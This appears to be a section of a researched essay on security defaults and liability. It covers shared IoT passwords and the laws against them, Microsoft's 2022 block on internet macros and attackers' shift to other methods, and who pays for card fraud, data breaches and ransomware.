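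### Why makers shipped shared passwords

Suppose a company makes a million home security cameras. If every camera accepts the user name "admin" and the password "admin", the factory can load the same software onto each one, one manual serves all buyers, and support staff can give any caller the password. With unique passwords, the factory would have to generate a million of them, load each into one camera and print it on that camera's label. At 10 cents a camera, that would cost $100,000. *Easier Said Than Done* (van Harten, Hernández Gañán and colleagues, 2023) quotes US government advice that makers use default passwords "to simplify setup".

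Makers also expected owners to replace the default password, but many people never take the time, according to a 2018 note on California's bill in the Open Legal Blog Archive.

An intruder who logs in to a camera can spy on its owner or add the camera to a botnet, a network of hijacked devices that floods websites with traffic. The camera keeps working, so the owner may not notice and has no reason to complain to the maker. Like the viruses Varian described in 2000, botnet attacks mostly harm strangers. Nobody presses the owner to fix the camera either, unless an internet provider quarantines the infected customer.

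### Mirai

The Mirai botnet showed in 2016 how much harm default passwords could do. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis et al., 2017) reconstructed its growth. Each infected device contacted random internet addresses, looking for devices that accepted remote logins through Telnet, an old and unencrypted protocol. When it found one, it tried 10 pairs of user names and passwords from a built-in list of 62. If a login worked, Mirai infected the new device, which began searching too.

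If Mirai had picked logins from its list with equal probability, a single visit to a device with one of those 62 logins would have succeeded 16% of the time, and at least one of 13 visits would have succeeded about 90% of the time. The list would almost never have worked against a random password of eight lower-case letters and digits, because there are 2.8 trillion such passwords.

Mirai infected about 65,000 devices in its first 20 hours and peaked at about 600,000, many of them cameras, video recorders and routers. Its operators attacked the website of the security journalist Brian Krebs, the French hosting company OVH and Dyn, which ran part of the internet's address system. When Dyn failed in October 2016, people could not reach many large websites that relied on it.

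### What the rules require

California acted first, passing a law in 2018 that took effect in 2020, as the security writer Schneier (2024) notes in *The UK Bans Default Passwords*. Others followed:

| Place | In force | Requirement on passwords | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | January 2020 | A different password on each unit, or a setup step that makes the user create a new login | State attorney general and local government lawyers |
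| United Kingdom | 29 April 2024 | A password that is unique to each unit and hard to guess, or one the user chooses | Office for Product Safety and Standards, for the Secretary of State |
| Australia | March 2026 | Much the same as in the UK | Department of Home Affairs |
| European Union | 11 December 2027 | No specific password rule, but a secure default configuration and protection from unauthorised access | National authorities |

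California requires "reasonable" security and accepts either design in the table as reasonable for devices that people can log in to from outside the local network. One of Schneier's readers pointed out that a maker can comply by forcing the user to create a new login without disabling the old one, so "admin" might still work.

The UK wording closes that gap. The UK Government's *The Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure (Security Requirements for Relevant Connectable Products)* (2023) requires every password on a device that has left its factory state to be unique to that unit or chosen by the user. A unique password can't follow a counter, as "password1" and "password2" do, or be based on public information. It can't be based on a serial number either, unless the maker scrambles the number with an accepted cryptographic method. Because the rule doesn't cover devices still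 in their factory state, a router could apparently still accept "admin" during setup if the owner had to choose a new password before using it. The UK Government has since amended the regulations so that a current security label from Japan's or Singapore's scheme also counts as compliance.

A maker that breaks the UK rules risks a fine of up to £10 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. The duties also cover importers and retailers, according to Carla V's NCSC post *Smart devices*. This matters because most of the devices come from abroad.

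The UK law covers products available to consumers, while the European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) also covers business products. The Act says regulation is needed because products have widespread flaws and users know too little to choose secure ones, much as Anderson argued with used cars. Its annex requires a "secure by default configuration" (quoted in Danish Standards' *Essential Cybersecurity Requirements*, 2025), though a maker and a business customer can agree otherwise for a tailor-made product. The annex also requires protection from unauthorised access by means such as authentication (cyberresilienceact.eu). These requirements are general, so a national authority would have to decide that a shared password breaks them, which should not be difficult.

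The EU has not changed its dates. Makers have had to report actively exploited flaws since 11 September 2026 (European Commission, *Safer and more secure digital products*, 2026). The configuration rules and the Act's other duties still apply from 11 December 2027, according to Stanislavova's 7 December article, *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). National authorities will be able to take products off the market and fine makers up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

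### How common shared passwords were before the UK ban

Blythe, Sombatruang and Johnson (2019), in *What security features and crime prevention advice is communicated*, looked for the manuals of 270 consumer devices and obtained 170. Of these, 4.7%, or about eight, documented a default password. This was most common for smart TVs.

The study came out before any of these laws took effect, so they can't explain the low figure. The figure may be too low, because a maker can ship a shared password without printing it in the manual. But it suggests that only a minority of popular consumer devices still had shared passwords three years after Mirai.

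In late 2023 and early 2024 the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) paid researchers to ask device makers about compliance. The researchers identified 394 companies, but only 33 took part, partly because some feared the consequences of admitting they did not comply. According to DSIT's *Cyber security of consumer IoT* (2024), 17 of the 33 already met the password rule on all their products. Six said it was not relevant to them, perhaps because their devices had no passwords. None said they did not intend to comply.

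The 52% is probably too high for makers as a whole, because a company whose products would break the upcoming law has good reason to avoid such a survey. The researchers also checked public information about 70 companies and judged 46% of them compliant or "somewhat compliant" on passwords, but this check can't establish what a company's devices do if the company publishes nothing about them. These figures measure something different from the 4.7%, because a company fails DSIT's test if a single old product breaks the rule, and a unique but weak password also fails.

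DSIT's respondents found the security requirements mostly easy to meet. They worried mainly about the timetable, because the law applied to goods already in warehouses and shops as well as to new ones. A maker can give each new camera its own password at little cost, but it may have to scrap or recycle finished cameras that share one.

The survey gives some reason to think that the deadline changed behaviour. Only 17 makers met the password rule on all products, but 28 thought they were likely to comply by 29 April 2024. Some of the other 11 may have been companies to which the rule didn't apply, and companies that want to look good will predict that they'll comply. The UK had asked for the same thing since 2018, as one of 13 guidelines in a voluntary code of practice. If the voluntary code had been enough, more makers would probably have adopted such a cheap measure in six years.

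### Tests of devices on sale

For *Am I Just Dumb?* (van Harten, Hernández Gañán and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Delft University of Technology bought six devices from Amazon's January 2025 best-seller lists: a smart plug, a hygrometer, a doorbell chime, a smart speaker, a printer and an indoor camera. They searched the devices, their apps, the makers' documents and public sources, and found no password shared across units. The printer had a PIN unique to each unit, printed inside the cartridge door. The camera had an optional local account that stayed off until the owner created a password. The team found no password on the other four devices themselves, which owners controlled through online accounts with the vendor.

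Six devices are too few to show that the practice has ended. If one in ten popular devices still had a shared password, more than half of random samples of six would include none of them. Best-sellers may also be better made than the cheapest products, and the researchers bought these six in the Netherlands, where the UK law does not apply.

The results suggest another reason for the decline. When an owner logs in through the vendor's app and an online account, the device may not need a password of its own. Vendors want such accounts anyway because they let people control a device by phone when they are away from home. Shared passwords might therefore have become rarer on new devices even without a law.

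*Still Smart, Still Insecure* reports Mandalari's tests of six devices on sale, including plugs, bulbs and a media streamer. None exposed unused network ports, the kind of opening that a botnet like Mirai looks for. But three accepted forged security certificates, which would let an attacker on the network intercept their encrypted traffic. She also tried guessing passwords from a list, but the article gives no result for that test.

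Mandalari's findings illustrate a weakness of narrow rules. The UK law made only three of the 13 guidelines mandatory. Manufacturers must avoid shared default passwords, provide a contact for reporting flaws, and publish how long they will supply security updates. A bulb that accepts a forged certificate can satisfy all three. Mandalari blames weak enforcement and verification rather than a lack of standards. Even the password rule takes some effort to check, because an inspector may have to buy two units and compare their passwords.

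### The yearly series on disclosure policies

The best before-and-after data concern another duty in the UK law. A vulnerability disclosure policy tells researchers how to report a flaw to the maker. The consultancy Copper Horse has checked every year since 2018 whether makers of popular devices publish one. Panesar, Neve and colleagues (2026), in *The State of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy Usage in Global Consumer IoT*, give the results, shown here beside a projection that extends the average gain from 2018 to 2022:

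| Year | Makers with a policy | Projection from 2018–2022 |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 9.7% | |
| 2019 | 13.3% | |
| 2020 | 18.9% | |
| 2021 | 21.6% | |
| 2022 | 27.1% | |
| 2023 | 24.0% | 31.5% |
| 2024 (UK rules in force from April) | 35.6% | 35.8% |
| 2025 | 40.5% | 40.2% |

Most of the jump of almost 12 points in 2024 does not appear to be an effect of the law. The share had fallen in 2023 because Copper Horse greatly enlarged its list of makers, and by 2024 it had returned to its earlier trend. In 2022, before the rules took effect, Copper Horse forecast a share of slightly under 40% for 2025.

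Returning to the trend was still an achievement, because the longer list seems to contain more makers without policies. The list also changes every year. In 2025 Copper Horse removed 35 companies and added 68, only 16 of which had a policy. Without the added companies, the share with a policy in 2025 would have been about 43%.

The UK law probably changed what makers publish, even though the overall share with a disclosure policy is about where the old trend would have put it. The law requires makers to say when a researcher who reports a flaw will receive an acknowledgement and updates, which few companies would think to publish unprompted. The share of makers with both a policy and some information on timing more than doubled between 2023 and 2024, and reached 27.7% in 2025. Some of the new policies mention the law by name.

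Copper Horse also compared 15 retailers around the world, checking up to 15 popular device makers at each. At three UK retailers, every maker checked had a policy, and the share exceeded 80% at nine of the 15 retailers overall. Moor (2026), who runs the IoT Security Foundation, the industry body that published the report with Copper Horse, credits the UK rules for the UK result. That is plausible because UK retailers are legally responsible for what they stock, but large UK shops may also stock more big brands than shops elsewhere.

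None of this measures passwords. A maker can publish a policy on its website in an afternoon, but giving each device a unique password requires a change in the factory. Anyone can also see when a policy is missing, so a maker that doesn't publish one is easier to catch.

### How much credit the laws deserve

Countries without such laws can't serve as a clean control group. Schneier argues that makers won't build one device for California or the UK and another for everyone else, so they will remove shared passwords everywhere. If so, the laws improved devices even in countries without them, and comparing countries would show no difference however well the laws had worked.

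DSIT's survey counts against the strongest version of that argument. California's rule had been in force for about four years, and US companies made 28% of the products that DSIT's researchers listed. If every maker had sold one California-compliant design worldwide, far more than half of the products should already have met the UK password rule. Some makers may not sell in California, and others may have met its rule with passwords that were too easy to guess to meet the UK's.

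Many makers are also hard for a British regulator to reach. Chinese companies made 25% of the listed products and British companies about 14%. Most of the brands (88%) sold their products through online marketplaces such as Amazon. The regulator can act against a large retailer in the UK, but a small foreign brand on a marketplace can close and reopen under another name.

Shared passwords were probably already declining on popular devices, and the laws probably pushed some slower makers to remove them and made it harder for new brands to bring them back. The size of the laws' effect is unknown. A better study would test devices bought before and after a rule took effect, from the same range of makers and including cheap marketplace brands, to see how many an attacker could enter with a password list like Mirai's. The UK government must publish its first review of the regulations by April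 2029, which may provide better evidence.

### Old devices and advice that doesn't fit new ones

The laws don't apply to devices that people already own. If households keep each device for eight years and replace devices at a steady rate, about 70% of the devices in British homes in late 2026 date from before the UK rules took effect. Attackers can still use Mirai's method against any of these that share a default password, so the harm will fall much more slowly than the proportion of new devices that have the flaw.

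Governments therefore still tell people to change default passwords. On the day the UK ban began, a post by Carla V advised consumers to change the password if a device came with one. The advice makes sense for an old camera, but owners often can't tell whether it applies to theirs. Van Harten et al. (2023) compared official advice from the UK, the US and the Netherlands with manuals, websites and videos for 40 popular devices. All three governments advised replacing default passwords with strong ones, but no source for any device gave enough information to do so.

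In the 2026 study, van Harten and colleagues gave 28 people the advice and asked each to apply it to three of the six devices. Participants knew that a setting might not exist. In 50 of the 84 attempts, they reached the password for their online account with the vendor, and in 49 of those they believed they had followed the advice. In another 33 they found no password setting, and in the last one a participant found the printer's PIN, which was already unique. Participants spent about eight hours in total and found no shared password.

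No participant concluded that the device had no such password. Half blamed themselves, and one asked, "Am I just dumb?" Participants had materials to hand and about ten minutes for each task, and most were highly educated, so an ordinary owner would probably do worse. Herley described this kind of burden.

The Delft researchers suggest that makers publish whether a device has the feature that each piece of common advice refers to. They prefer designs that leave the owner nothing to find or change, such as a unique password or automatic updates.

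## Office macros, before and after the default was changed

In 2022 Microsoft began to block Office macros by default in files from the internet, 27 years after the first well-known Word virus. No law required the change, whereas laws did force changes to shared passwords on devices. Security firms counted macro attacks before and after the change.

### What macros do for a business

Macros are small programs inside Office documents, usually written in Visual Basic for Applications (VBA). Suppose the company behind the dental booking software emails each practice a weekly spreadsheet with a macro that adds up unpaid bills and prints reminder letters. If the macro saves an hour a week at each of 200 practices, then without it they would together spend about 10,000 more hours a year on this work.

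Microsoft's *Macros from the internet are blocked by default in Office* describes similar uses, such as business applications that regularly send reports containing macros, and finance departments that share such files online. It advises companies to find out which of their files contain macros before the change, which suggests that many don't know. *MEADE* (2018), a study of malicious email attachments, describes how this forces defenders to choose between taking useful functions away from customers and letting malware spread.

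### From the Concept virus to ransomware

The Concept macro virus spread through Word documents in 1995, and Melissa followed in March 1999. When someone opened a document infected with Melissa, the virus used Outlook to send copies to the first 50 people in the address book. It disrupted about a million email accounts, and the FBI estimated that the clean-up cost up to $80 million. After that, neither Microsoft nor its customers could claim they didn't know macros were dangerous.

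Later attackers wanted money. *Analysis and Correlation of Visual Evidence in Campaigns of Malicious Office Documents* (2021) reports that the most common method is a macro that runs when the document opens and downloads the real malware. In 2015 the email-security company Proofpoint said that criminals had returned to macros over the previous nine months because macros were cheap and effective, as Information Security Buzz reported. Many of those macros installed Dridex, which targets bank accounts.

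A separate trade in access to companies' networks then developed. Groups known as initial access brokers break in and sell the access, sometimes to ransomware crews, who lock a victim's files and demand payment. One broker, TA570, used macros almost exclusively before Microsoft changed the default, according to CyberScoop's *Cybercriminals have adapted since Microsoft's decision to block macros* (2023).

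IT Brew's *After some block and forth, Microsoft stops Office macros by default* (2022) cites the security company Expel, which looked at intrusions that seemed to be leading to ransomware in early 2022. In 82% of them, attackers started with either a Word document containing macros or a zipped JavaScript file. The figure combines the two, so the share for macros alone was lower.

### A warning with a button

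For about two decades, Microsoft's main protection against malicious macros was a warning that users could override. *The Death of "Please Enable Macros" and What it Means* (Check Point Research, 2022) notes that macros were "technically" blocked by default even before 2022, but users could enable them with one click. Thurrott reports that Microsoft later acknowledged that people "unknowingly" enabled malicious macros this way.

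Attackers designed their documents to get that click. Sophos' *That didn't last* describes documents with instructions on which button to press, often with an arrow pointing to it and a believable reason to press it. Others displayed fake warnings, according to *An Analysis of Malware Trends in Enterprise Networks* (2019).

The macro warning left the decision to employees who couldn't read the program inside the file. Suppose an accounts clerk opens five files with macros from suppliers each week, and one file in a thousand is malicious. The warning looks the same every time. Enabling the macros is the right choice 999 times out of 1,000, and refusing leaves an invoice unpaid. As with the security advice Herley studied, ignoring the warning is reasonable for the clerk. But if an attacker emails 300 employees and each has a 1% chance of enabling the macro, the chance that at least one does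 is about 95%. Approval prompts for AI agents have a similar weakness. Microsoft (2026) reports that they were ignored in its own security tests.

Companies with good IT departments could avoid the problem. In 2016 Microsoft gave administrators a tool to control when and where macros could run, according to Vumetric's *Microsoft rolls back default macro blocks in Office without telling anyone* (2022). They could block macros in files from the internet and prevent employees from overriding the block. But the block was off by default, and Sophos' *Office macro security on again off again feature now back on again* says that turning it on was difficult for small businesses and home users. Microsoft's documentation says that its policies for managing macros work only in the enterprise edition of its Office subscription, not in the edition for smaller businesses.

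### The block, the pause and the resumption

Microsoft announced on 7 February 2022 that Office would block VBA macros in files from the internet. Windows already attached a hidden label, the Mark of the Web, to downloads and email attachments. Under the new default, if Office finds this label, it shows a banner without an "Enable content" button. A user who still wants to run the macro has to open the file's properties and tick "Unblock".

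Customers on a preview version began receiving the block on 12 April. On 6 July a customer asked on Microsoft's blog whether the company had removed it. Angela Robertson of Microsoft replied that "based on feedback received, a rollback has started" and apologised for not announcing it first, according to No Longer Set's *Microsoft Backtracks (Temporarily?) on Policy to Block All Macros* (2022). Five days later Microsoft said the pause was temporary and would let it make the change easier to use. Shane Huntley of Google's Threat Analysis Group called the reversal a "sad decision", according to TechSpot's *Microsoft reverses Office macro blocking, which raises security concerns* (2022).

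Microsoft announced on 20 July that the block would return, and it began to reach ordinary subscribers on 27 July. Companies on the slowest update schedule received it in January 2023.

ThreatDown's *Microsoft appears to be rolling back Office Macro blocking* (2022) noted that Microsoft had said little about why it had paused the change. Some of the complaints may have come from companies whose own files stopped working. According to Microsoft's documentation, Office can mistake a file on a company's internal network for one from the internet, for example when staff open a shared drive by its IP address.

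The new setting is a default, so companies can still choose to run macros from outside. Administrators can allow them by policy, mark certain folders as trusted or accept macros signed by a known supplier. Files that a user had enabled before the change also keep working. But a company that does nothing now has the block, when before 2022 it would have had only the warning. Accepting the risk for a whole company now takes a deliberate decision, usually by someone in IT.

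### How far macro attacks fell

The best-known figure comes from Proofpoint's *How Threat Actors Are Adapting to a Post-Macro World* (2022), which found that attackers' use of macro attachments fell by about 66% between October 2021 and June 2022. Proofpoint counted email campaigns its researchers had analysed by hand, not individual messages or victims. The figure covers VBA macros and XL4 macros, an older kind specific to Excel that Microsoft had said in October 2021 it would disable.

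Proofpoint's figures end in June 2022, a month before the VBA block reached most subscribers, so the block itself can't have caused most of the drop in VBA campaigns. Proofpoint attributes the drop to attackers changing methods in response to the announcements. NCSC Ireland's *TTP Advisory* (2022), a government warning from that June, also says the changes forced attackers to adapt.

Proofpoint saw just under 70 campaigns with VBA macros in October 2021 and just over 21 in June 2022, according to Computer Weekly. Vumetric's *No more macros?* (2023) reports that Proofpoint counted more than 700 in 2021, or about 58 a month. The fall is still about 64% when measured from that average, so choosing October as the starting point makes little difference. The end of the period is less certain, because one group's activity can change the monthly count considerably. The use of XL4 macros jumped in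 March 2022, probably because the group behind the Emotet malware was unusually active, and dropped when the group became quieter in April.

Later data make the case much stronger. IBM (2024) found that the number of spam emails carrying documents with malicious VBA macros fell by 93% from 2022 to 2023, with almost none after late March 2023. The operation that disrupted Qakbot, malware spread by several brokers, came that August, so it can't explain the fall. Proofpoint also found that macros barely appeared in its campaign data in early 2023. The two companies see different customers' email and count different things, yet both found that a method attackers had used for more than 25 years had nearly disappeared within about a year of the announcement.

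### What attackers did instead

Attackers first turned to file types that the new block didn't cover. Proofpoint found that campaigns using container files, which hold other files inside them, or Windows shortcut files rose by nearly 175% between October 2021 and June 2022. For shortcut files alone the increase was 1,675%, though a percentage that large usually means that the starting number was small. Most of the replacements did not last long:

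| Method | Period of heavy use | What ended it |
|---|---|---|
| Disk-image files | 2022 | Probably a Microsoft update in November 2022 and better email filters |
| Web-page attachments that assemble malware on the victim's computer | Mid-2022 to early 2023 | Probably better detection |
| OneNote files | January to March 2023 | Probably a Microsoft block in April 2023 |
| Links, and PDF files containing links | From about the end of 2022 | Still common |

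Few legitimate senders email disk images, so a company can reject them all, but it can't reject every email that contains a link. IBM gives this as the reason attackers kept using links and PDFs. Businesses had also needed macros too much to block them.

Attackers also exploited software that companies had not patched. In IBM's 2023 data, the flaw that malicious emails used most often was in Office's equation editor, and Microsoft had patched it in November 2017.

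The total amount of malicious email did not fall. Trend Micro's *Email Threat Landscape Report* credits the macro block with a 32% drop in known malware files in 2022, but detections of previously unknown malware rose from 2.5 million to more than 3.7 million. Together, the two rose from about 3.2 million to 4.2 million. Trend Micro's *Email Threat Landscape Report 2023* (2024) counted 19.1 million malware files in 2023, but this jump is little evidence of the block's effect, because the company attributed it to phishing links inside attachments, which it counts as malware files.

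By 2026 most malicious attachments no longer carried malware. Microsoft's *Email threat landscape Q2 2026 trends and insights* (2026) reports that 94% to 96% of malicious attachments and similar payloads were meant to steal passwords, mostly through fake sign-in pages, and only 4% to 6% delivered malware.

Criminals now often persuade people to install malware themselves. In an attack called ClickFix, a web page claims that something is wrong with the visitor's computer and gives instructions for a "fix", which is really a command that installs malware. ClickFix accounted for 47% of the break-ins whose starting point Microsoft's Defender Experts team investigated in 2025, according to The Hacker News' *17,000 URLs Reveal How ClickFix Turns Trusted Websites Into Malware Traps* (2026). Palmer (2026), in *ClickFix Now Cybercriminals' Favorite Malware Delivery Technique*, reports that the security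 company ReliaQuest also ranks it first. ClickFix is much like the old trick of pointing an arrow at "Enable content", but it doesn't need Office.

Ransomware also continued after the change. Extortion or ransomware drove at least 52% of attacks with a known motive, according to Microsoft's *Extortion and ransomware drive over half of cyberattacks* (2025).

These figures don't show whether the block reduced the number of victims, because they mostly count attempts or describe the attacks that succeeded. Suppose attackers once sent 100,000 macro documents and infected one recipient in 1,000, or 100 people. If a replacement works on only one recipient in 5,000 and they send three times as many messages, they infect 60 people, 40% fewer than before. Nobody has published the success rates needed to do this calculation with real numbers, but attackers' behavior suggests that their work became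 harder. TA570, the group that had relied on macros, tried as many as six different methods in one month. It would have had little reason to keep switching if the replacements had worked as well as macros.

### Why Microsoft waited, and why it acted

Microsoft could have made the change at least six years earlier. The Mark of the Web already existed, and Office had let administrators impose the same block since 2016.

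The July reversal suggests one reason for the delay. Customers complain to Microsoft the same day a spreadsheet stops working, but they never find out about the infections they avoid. Microsoft received the complaints, while the victims paid for most of the damage from malicious macros, which is the conflict of interests Anderson and Moore describe. Customers also had little power to demand a safer product, because a company with thousands of spreadsheets full of macros would find it expensive to switch suppliers.

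Large companies could have blocked macros on their own, and those that left them on had accepted the risk. But a company that blocked macros while its suppliers still sent them would have had to argue with each supplier. When Microsoft changed the default for everyone, suppliers had a reason to stop sending macros or to sign them.

In its announcement, reproduced in donlineuk's *Helping users stay safe* (2022), Microsoft cited the pandemic, record numbers of people working remotely and soaring ransomware profits as reasons for the change. Ransomware is the most convincing reason, because a crew that shuts down a hospital does far more harm than a virus that clogs its email. But ransomware had been a serious problem for years, so it doesn't explain why Microsoft acted in 2022. TechTarget's *Microsoft disables VBA macros by default* found the timing unclear, and Microsoft declined to comment.

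Subscriptions probably made the decision to change the default easier. In 1999 most customers would have received a new default only when they bought the next version of Office, and Microsoft could not easily have reversed the change. By 2022 it could send the change to a small group first, withdraw it when customers objected, and restore it three weeks later.

The change worked quickly because one company controlled the setting in a product that much of the business world used. No single device maker could have ended shared passwords this way, and nobody has that kind of control over how developers write database commands.

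## Who pays for a security failure: card fraud, data breaches, software and agents

Microsoft did not have to pay for the damage macros caused, and took 27 years to block them by default. Payment cards are a useful comparison because courts, regulators and card networks have repeatedly changed who pays for fraud. Each time, banks or shops changed what they did, but the system didn't always become safer.

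### Disputed cash-machine withdrawals

Suppose a customer finds a $200 withdrawal on her bank statement and says she didn't make it. She may be lying, a relative may have borrowed her card, or a bank employee may have stolen the money. If neither side can show what happened, the side that has to prove its case bears the loss.

Citibank insisted that Dorothy Judd had made several withdrawals she denied making. The judge in *Judd v Citibank* ruled that the bank couldn't rely on the claim that its systems were infallible, because no customer could disprove it. After the ruling, according to Anderson's *Liability and Computer Security*, US banks had to refund a disputed withdrawal within 30 days unless they could prove that the customer was attempting fraud, while British banks told customers who complained that they were mistaken or lying, or that a friend or relative had robbed them.

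Anderson found that British banks spent more on security than US banks, although people sometimes retell the comparison as US banks spending more because they were liable. British banks bought security modules, which are in effect computers in safes that hide customers' PINs even from the bank's own programmers, while most US banks encrypted PINs in ordinary software. *Why Cryptosystems Fail* reports that at least 1,000 US banks processed their own transactions, but only 300 processing centres had bought security modules by late 1990. In cities with more crime, US banks put cameras at cash machines, which helped to settle disputes. Anderson concludes that British banks wanted the modules mainly as something to point to when a customer sued, since a bank that won the dispute avoided the loss.

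British bankers predicted that a refund rule would lead to a huge number of false claims. In the US, false claims cost the average bank about $15,000 a year.

Anderson also argues that the British rule made staff careless. He estimates that a bank with 50,000 employees that handed out cards and PINs through its branches could expect about two thefts by staff every working day. Those thefts usually happened near the victim's home, and the banks took this as evidence that customers were careless with their cards. When a police constable named Munden complained about six withdrawals he didn't recall, his bank had him prosecuted for attempted deception. The trial revealed that the bank had no security management and had not investigated 150 to 200 other disputed transactions. The court convicted him anyway, but he cleared his name on appeal in 1996.

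According to Anderson, US banks suffered much less fraud than European ones. That is plausible but hard to check, because British banks turned complaints away and kept no central record of them. A British minister said in 1992 that errors affected at most one withdrawal in 1.5 million. The banks later admitted to one in 34,000, and Anderson guessed one in 10,000. For someone who uses a cash machine weekly for 50 years, the chance of at least one wrong debit would be 7% at the banks' rate and 23% at Anderson's. Anderson was not a neutral observer, because he was advising customers who were suing the banks.

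### The 2015 shift of liability for counterfeit cards

A card's chip produces a new code for each payment, whereas its magnetic stripe always holds the same data, so it is easy to copy. Before October 2015, the US bank that issued a card usually paid for counterfeit fraud in shops, so a shop gained little from buying a terminal that could read chips.

The card networks changed this through their own rules, without a new law. They announced in 2011 and 2012 that from 1 October 2015 a shop would pay if a criminal used a counterfeit of a chip card at a terminal that couldn't read chips. The issuing bank would still pay if both sides had adopted chips or neither had. Petrol stations had until October 2020.

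Suppose a shop takes $1 million a year in card payments, and nine cents of every $100 is counterfeit fraud, roughly the 2015 rate on one kind of debit card. The fraud comes to $900 a year. A $500 chip terminal pays for itself within seven months if the shop bears that loss, but never if the bank does. The incentive to upgrade also grows as other shops install chip terminals, because criminals then concentrate on the shops without them.

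Shops and banks did adopt chips. The share of in-person credit and debit card payments that used both a chip card and a chip terminal rose from less than 5% in 2015 to nearly 90% in 2022, according to Hayashi (2025), in *Did Card-Present Fraud Rates Decline in the United States After the Migration*. Visa (2019) reports that between September 2015 and March 2019, counterfeit fraud fell 87% at shops that had completed the upgrade and 62% across all US shops.

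Criminals moved to payments that don't need a physical card. Gerdes, Greene and Liu (2018), in *Changes in U.S. Payments Fraud from 2012 to 2016*, give the totals from card networks:

| | 2015 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of in-person card spending that used a chip | 3.2% | 26.4% |
| In-person card fraud | $3.68 billion | $2.91 billion |
| Remote card fraud, mostly online | $3.40 billion | $4.57 billion |
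| Total | $7.08 billion | $7.48 billion |

In-person fraud fell by $0.77 billion while remote fraud rose by $1.17 billion. Fraud per dollar spent hardly changed. Some of the rise in remote fraud would have happened anyway, because people were shopping online more, so these figures don't show how many criminals switched from in-person to remote fraud.

The fall in counterfeit fraud may not have lasted either. Hayashi found that on debit card networks that don't usually ask for a PIN, such as Visa and Mastercard, it fell from 9.0 cents per $100 in 2015 to 6.6 in 2017, then rose to 9.1 in 2021. On the networks that grew out of cash machines, which usually ask for a PIN, it fell from 3.2 cents to 1.7 between 2015 and 2021. These figures don't necessarily conflict with Visa's, because Visa's include credit cards and stop in 2019, and because Hayashi had to estimate how much debit spending took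 place in person.

Part of the problem is that US cards kept the magnetic stripe. Criminals copy it onto a card with a deliberately damaged chip, and the terminal falls back to reading the stripe. US networks also didn't require PINs. Fraud with lost or stolen cards on the Visa-type networks nearly tripled between 2015 and 2021, from 1.6 to 4.5 cents per $100. In France and Australia, counterfeit fraud was about 0.1 cents per $100.

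The shift in liability therefore rewarded shops for buying terminals, and they bought them, but it gave banks no new reason to drop the stripe or require a PIN. It may even have weakened the reasons banks already had, since their share of the losses fell. In 2021, shops on those networks lost 7.9 cents per $100 to in-person fraud, compared with 4.3 cents for banks.

### Laws that make companies admit a breach

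A cheaper way to make a careless company bear some of the cost is to require it to tell people when someone has stolen their data. The company has to pay for letters and call centres, and it may lose customers. California's notification law, the first in the US, took effect in 2003, and 45 states had one by the end of 2009.

Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?*, compared states that adopted these laws at different times. They tested whether the identity thefts that victims reported to the Federal Trade Commission fell in a state after its law began, compared with other states in the same half-year. The data covered each state for every half-year from 2002 to 2009, which gave 800 observations. They adjusted for population, income, unemployment, other kinds of fraud and related laws, such as those that let people freeze their credit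 records. They did not find that the states with the most identity theft had acted first, a pattern that could have made the laws look more or less effective than they were.

They estimated that the laws reduced identity theft caused by breaches by 6.1% on average. Schneier's *State Data Breach Notification Laws* reports that their first draft, which used data up to 2007, found a reduction of about 2%, and iTnews' *Do data breach notification laws lower the risk of ID theft?* quotes the draft's conclusion that the effect was not statistically significant. A later draft put the reduction at 5.7%. More years of data probably made the estimate more precise, but it deserves some caution because it roughly tripled between versions.

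The 6.1% is also hard to interpret because Romanosky and colleagues counted all reported identity thefts, including those that began with a stolen wallet, since victims often don't know the cause. If all reports fell by 6.1% and breaches caused 35% of thefts, the highest share they cite, thefts from breaches must have fallen by about 17%, which would be a large effect for a law that only requires a notification letter.

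The laws could work in two ways. People who receive a letter can close accounts or freeze their credit, and companies can improve their security to avoid sending letters. The study measures the combined effect, so it can't show that any company improved its security.

*Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (Hydari, Liang and Telang, 2024) tested whether customers punish a company after a data breach. In September 2014 a journalist revealed that criminals had been stealing card numbers from Home Depot, the largest US home-improvement chain. The company later put the total at 56 million. The study used debit-card sales at 302 Home Depot stores for the 20 weeks around the news. It compared the 188 stores that had a Lowe's, the chain's main rival, within three miles to the 114 that didn't, because customers can switch only if they have somewhere else to shop.

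The study found no difference in sales. The margin of error is wide enough that sales could have fallen by about 16%, but the count of store visits is more precise and makes a fall of more than about 5% unlikely. The comparison would miss customers who stayed away from both kinds of store, and it is weak evidence about breaches of medical or other private records. Shoppers whose card numbers leak have little to fear, since the bank or the shop normally pays for the fraud. Home Depot warned investors about lawsuits and repairs, but did not mention lost sales.

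Kesari (2022), in *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?*, found that requiring companies to tell customers about a breach had only a small effect by itself. Laws that also required companies to tell a state regulator cut reports of identity theft by about 10%, perhaps because a regulator, unlike a customer, can investigate. Laws that didn't exempt low-risk breaches raised reports by 4%, perhaps because people who get many letters stop reading them, or because letters prompt people to report thefts they would otherwise have ignored.

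### What insurers' demands achieved

An insurer that pays for break-ins has a reason to make its customers more careful, and it can refuse to cover those who aren't. Insurers used to sell cyber policies without requiring any particular protection, but many now insist on multi-factor authentication, according to CPO Magazine. Staff then need something besides a password to log in, such as a code from a phone.

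It is uncertain how many insurers require multi-factor authentication (MFA). Many websites credit a figure of 96% to the insurance broker Marsh McLennan, but it seems to have no source. *No MFA, No Policy*, from Secret Double Octopus, a company that sells login technology, could not find the figure in any Marsh publication and reports that one broker put the share closer to 80%.

Evidence that the demands reduced break-ins is weaker still. In August 2025 Marsh published a study comparing thousands of companies' answers about their security with their later insurance claims. Such data can show that companies with stronger logins claim less often, but those companies may also patch faster and train their staff better, and some would have adopted stronger logins without an insurer asking. A better test would measure break-ins just before and after insurers required stronger logins, and compare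 the change with that at similar companies whose insurers didn't require them.

Insurers also depend on what customers tell them. In 2022 Travelers asked a US court to cancel the policy of International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer that had been attacked with ransomware. Travelers said the company had claimed to protect its servers with multi-factor authentication but used it only for its firewall. The company agreed to give up the policy. The case gave other customers a reason to answer honestly, but Travelers discovered the problem only after the attack.

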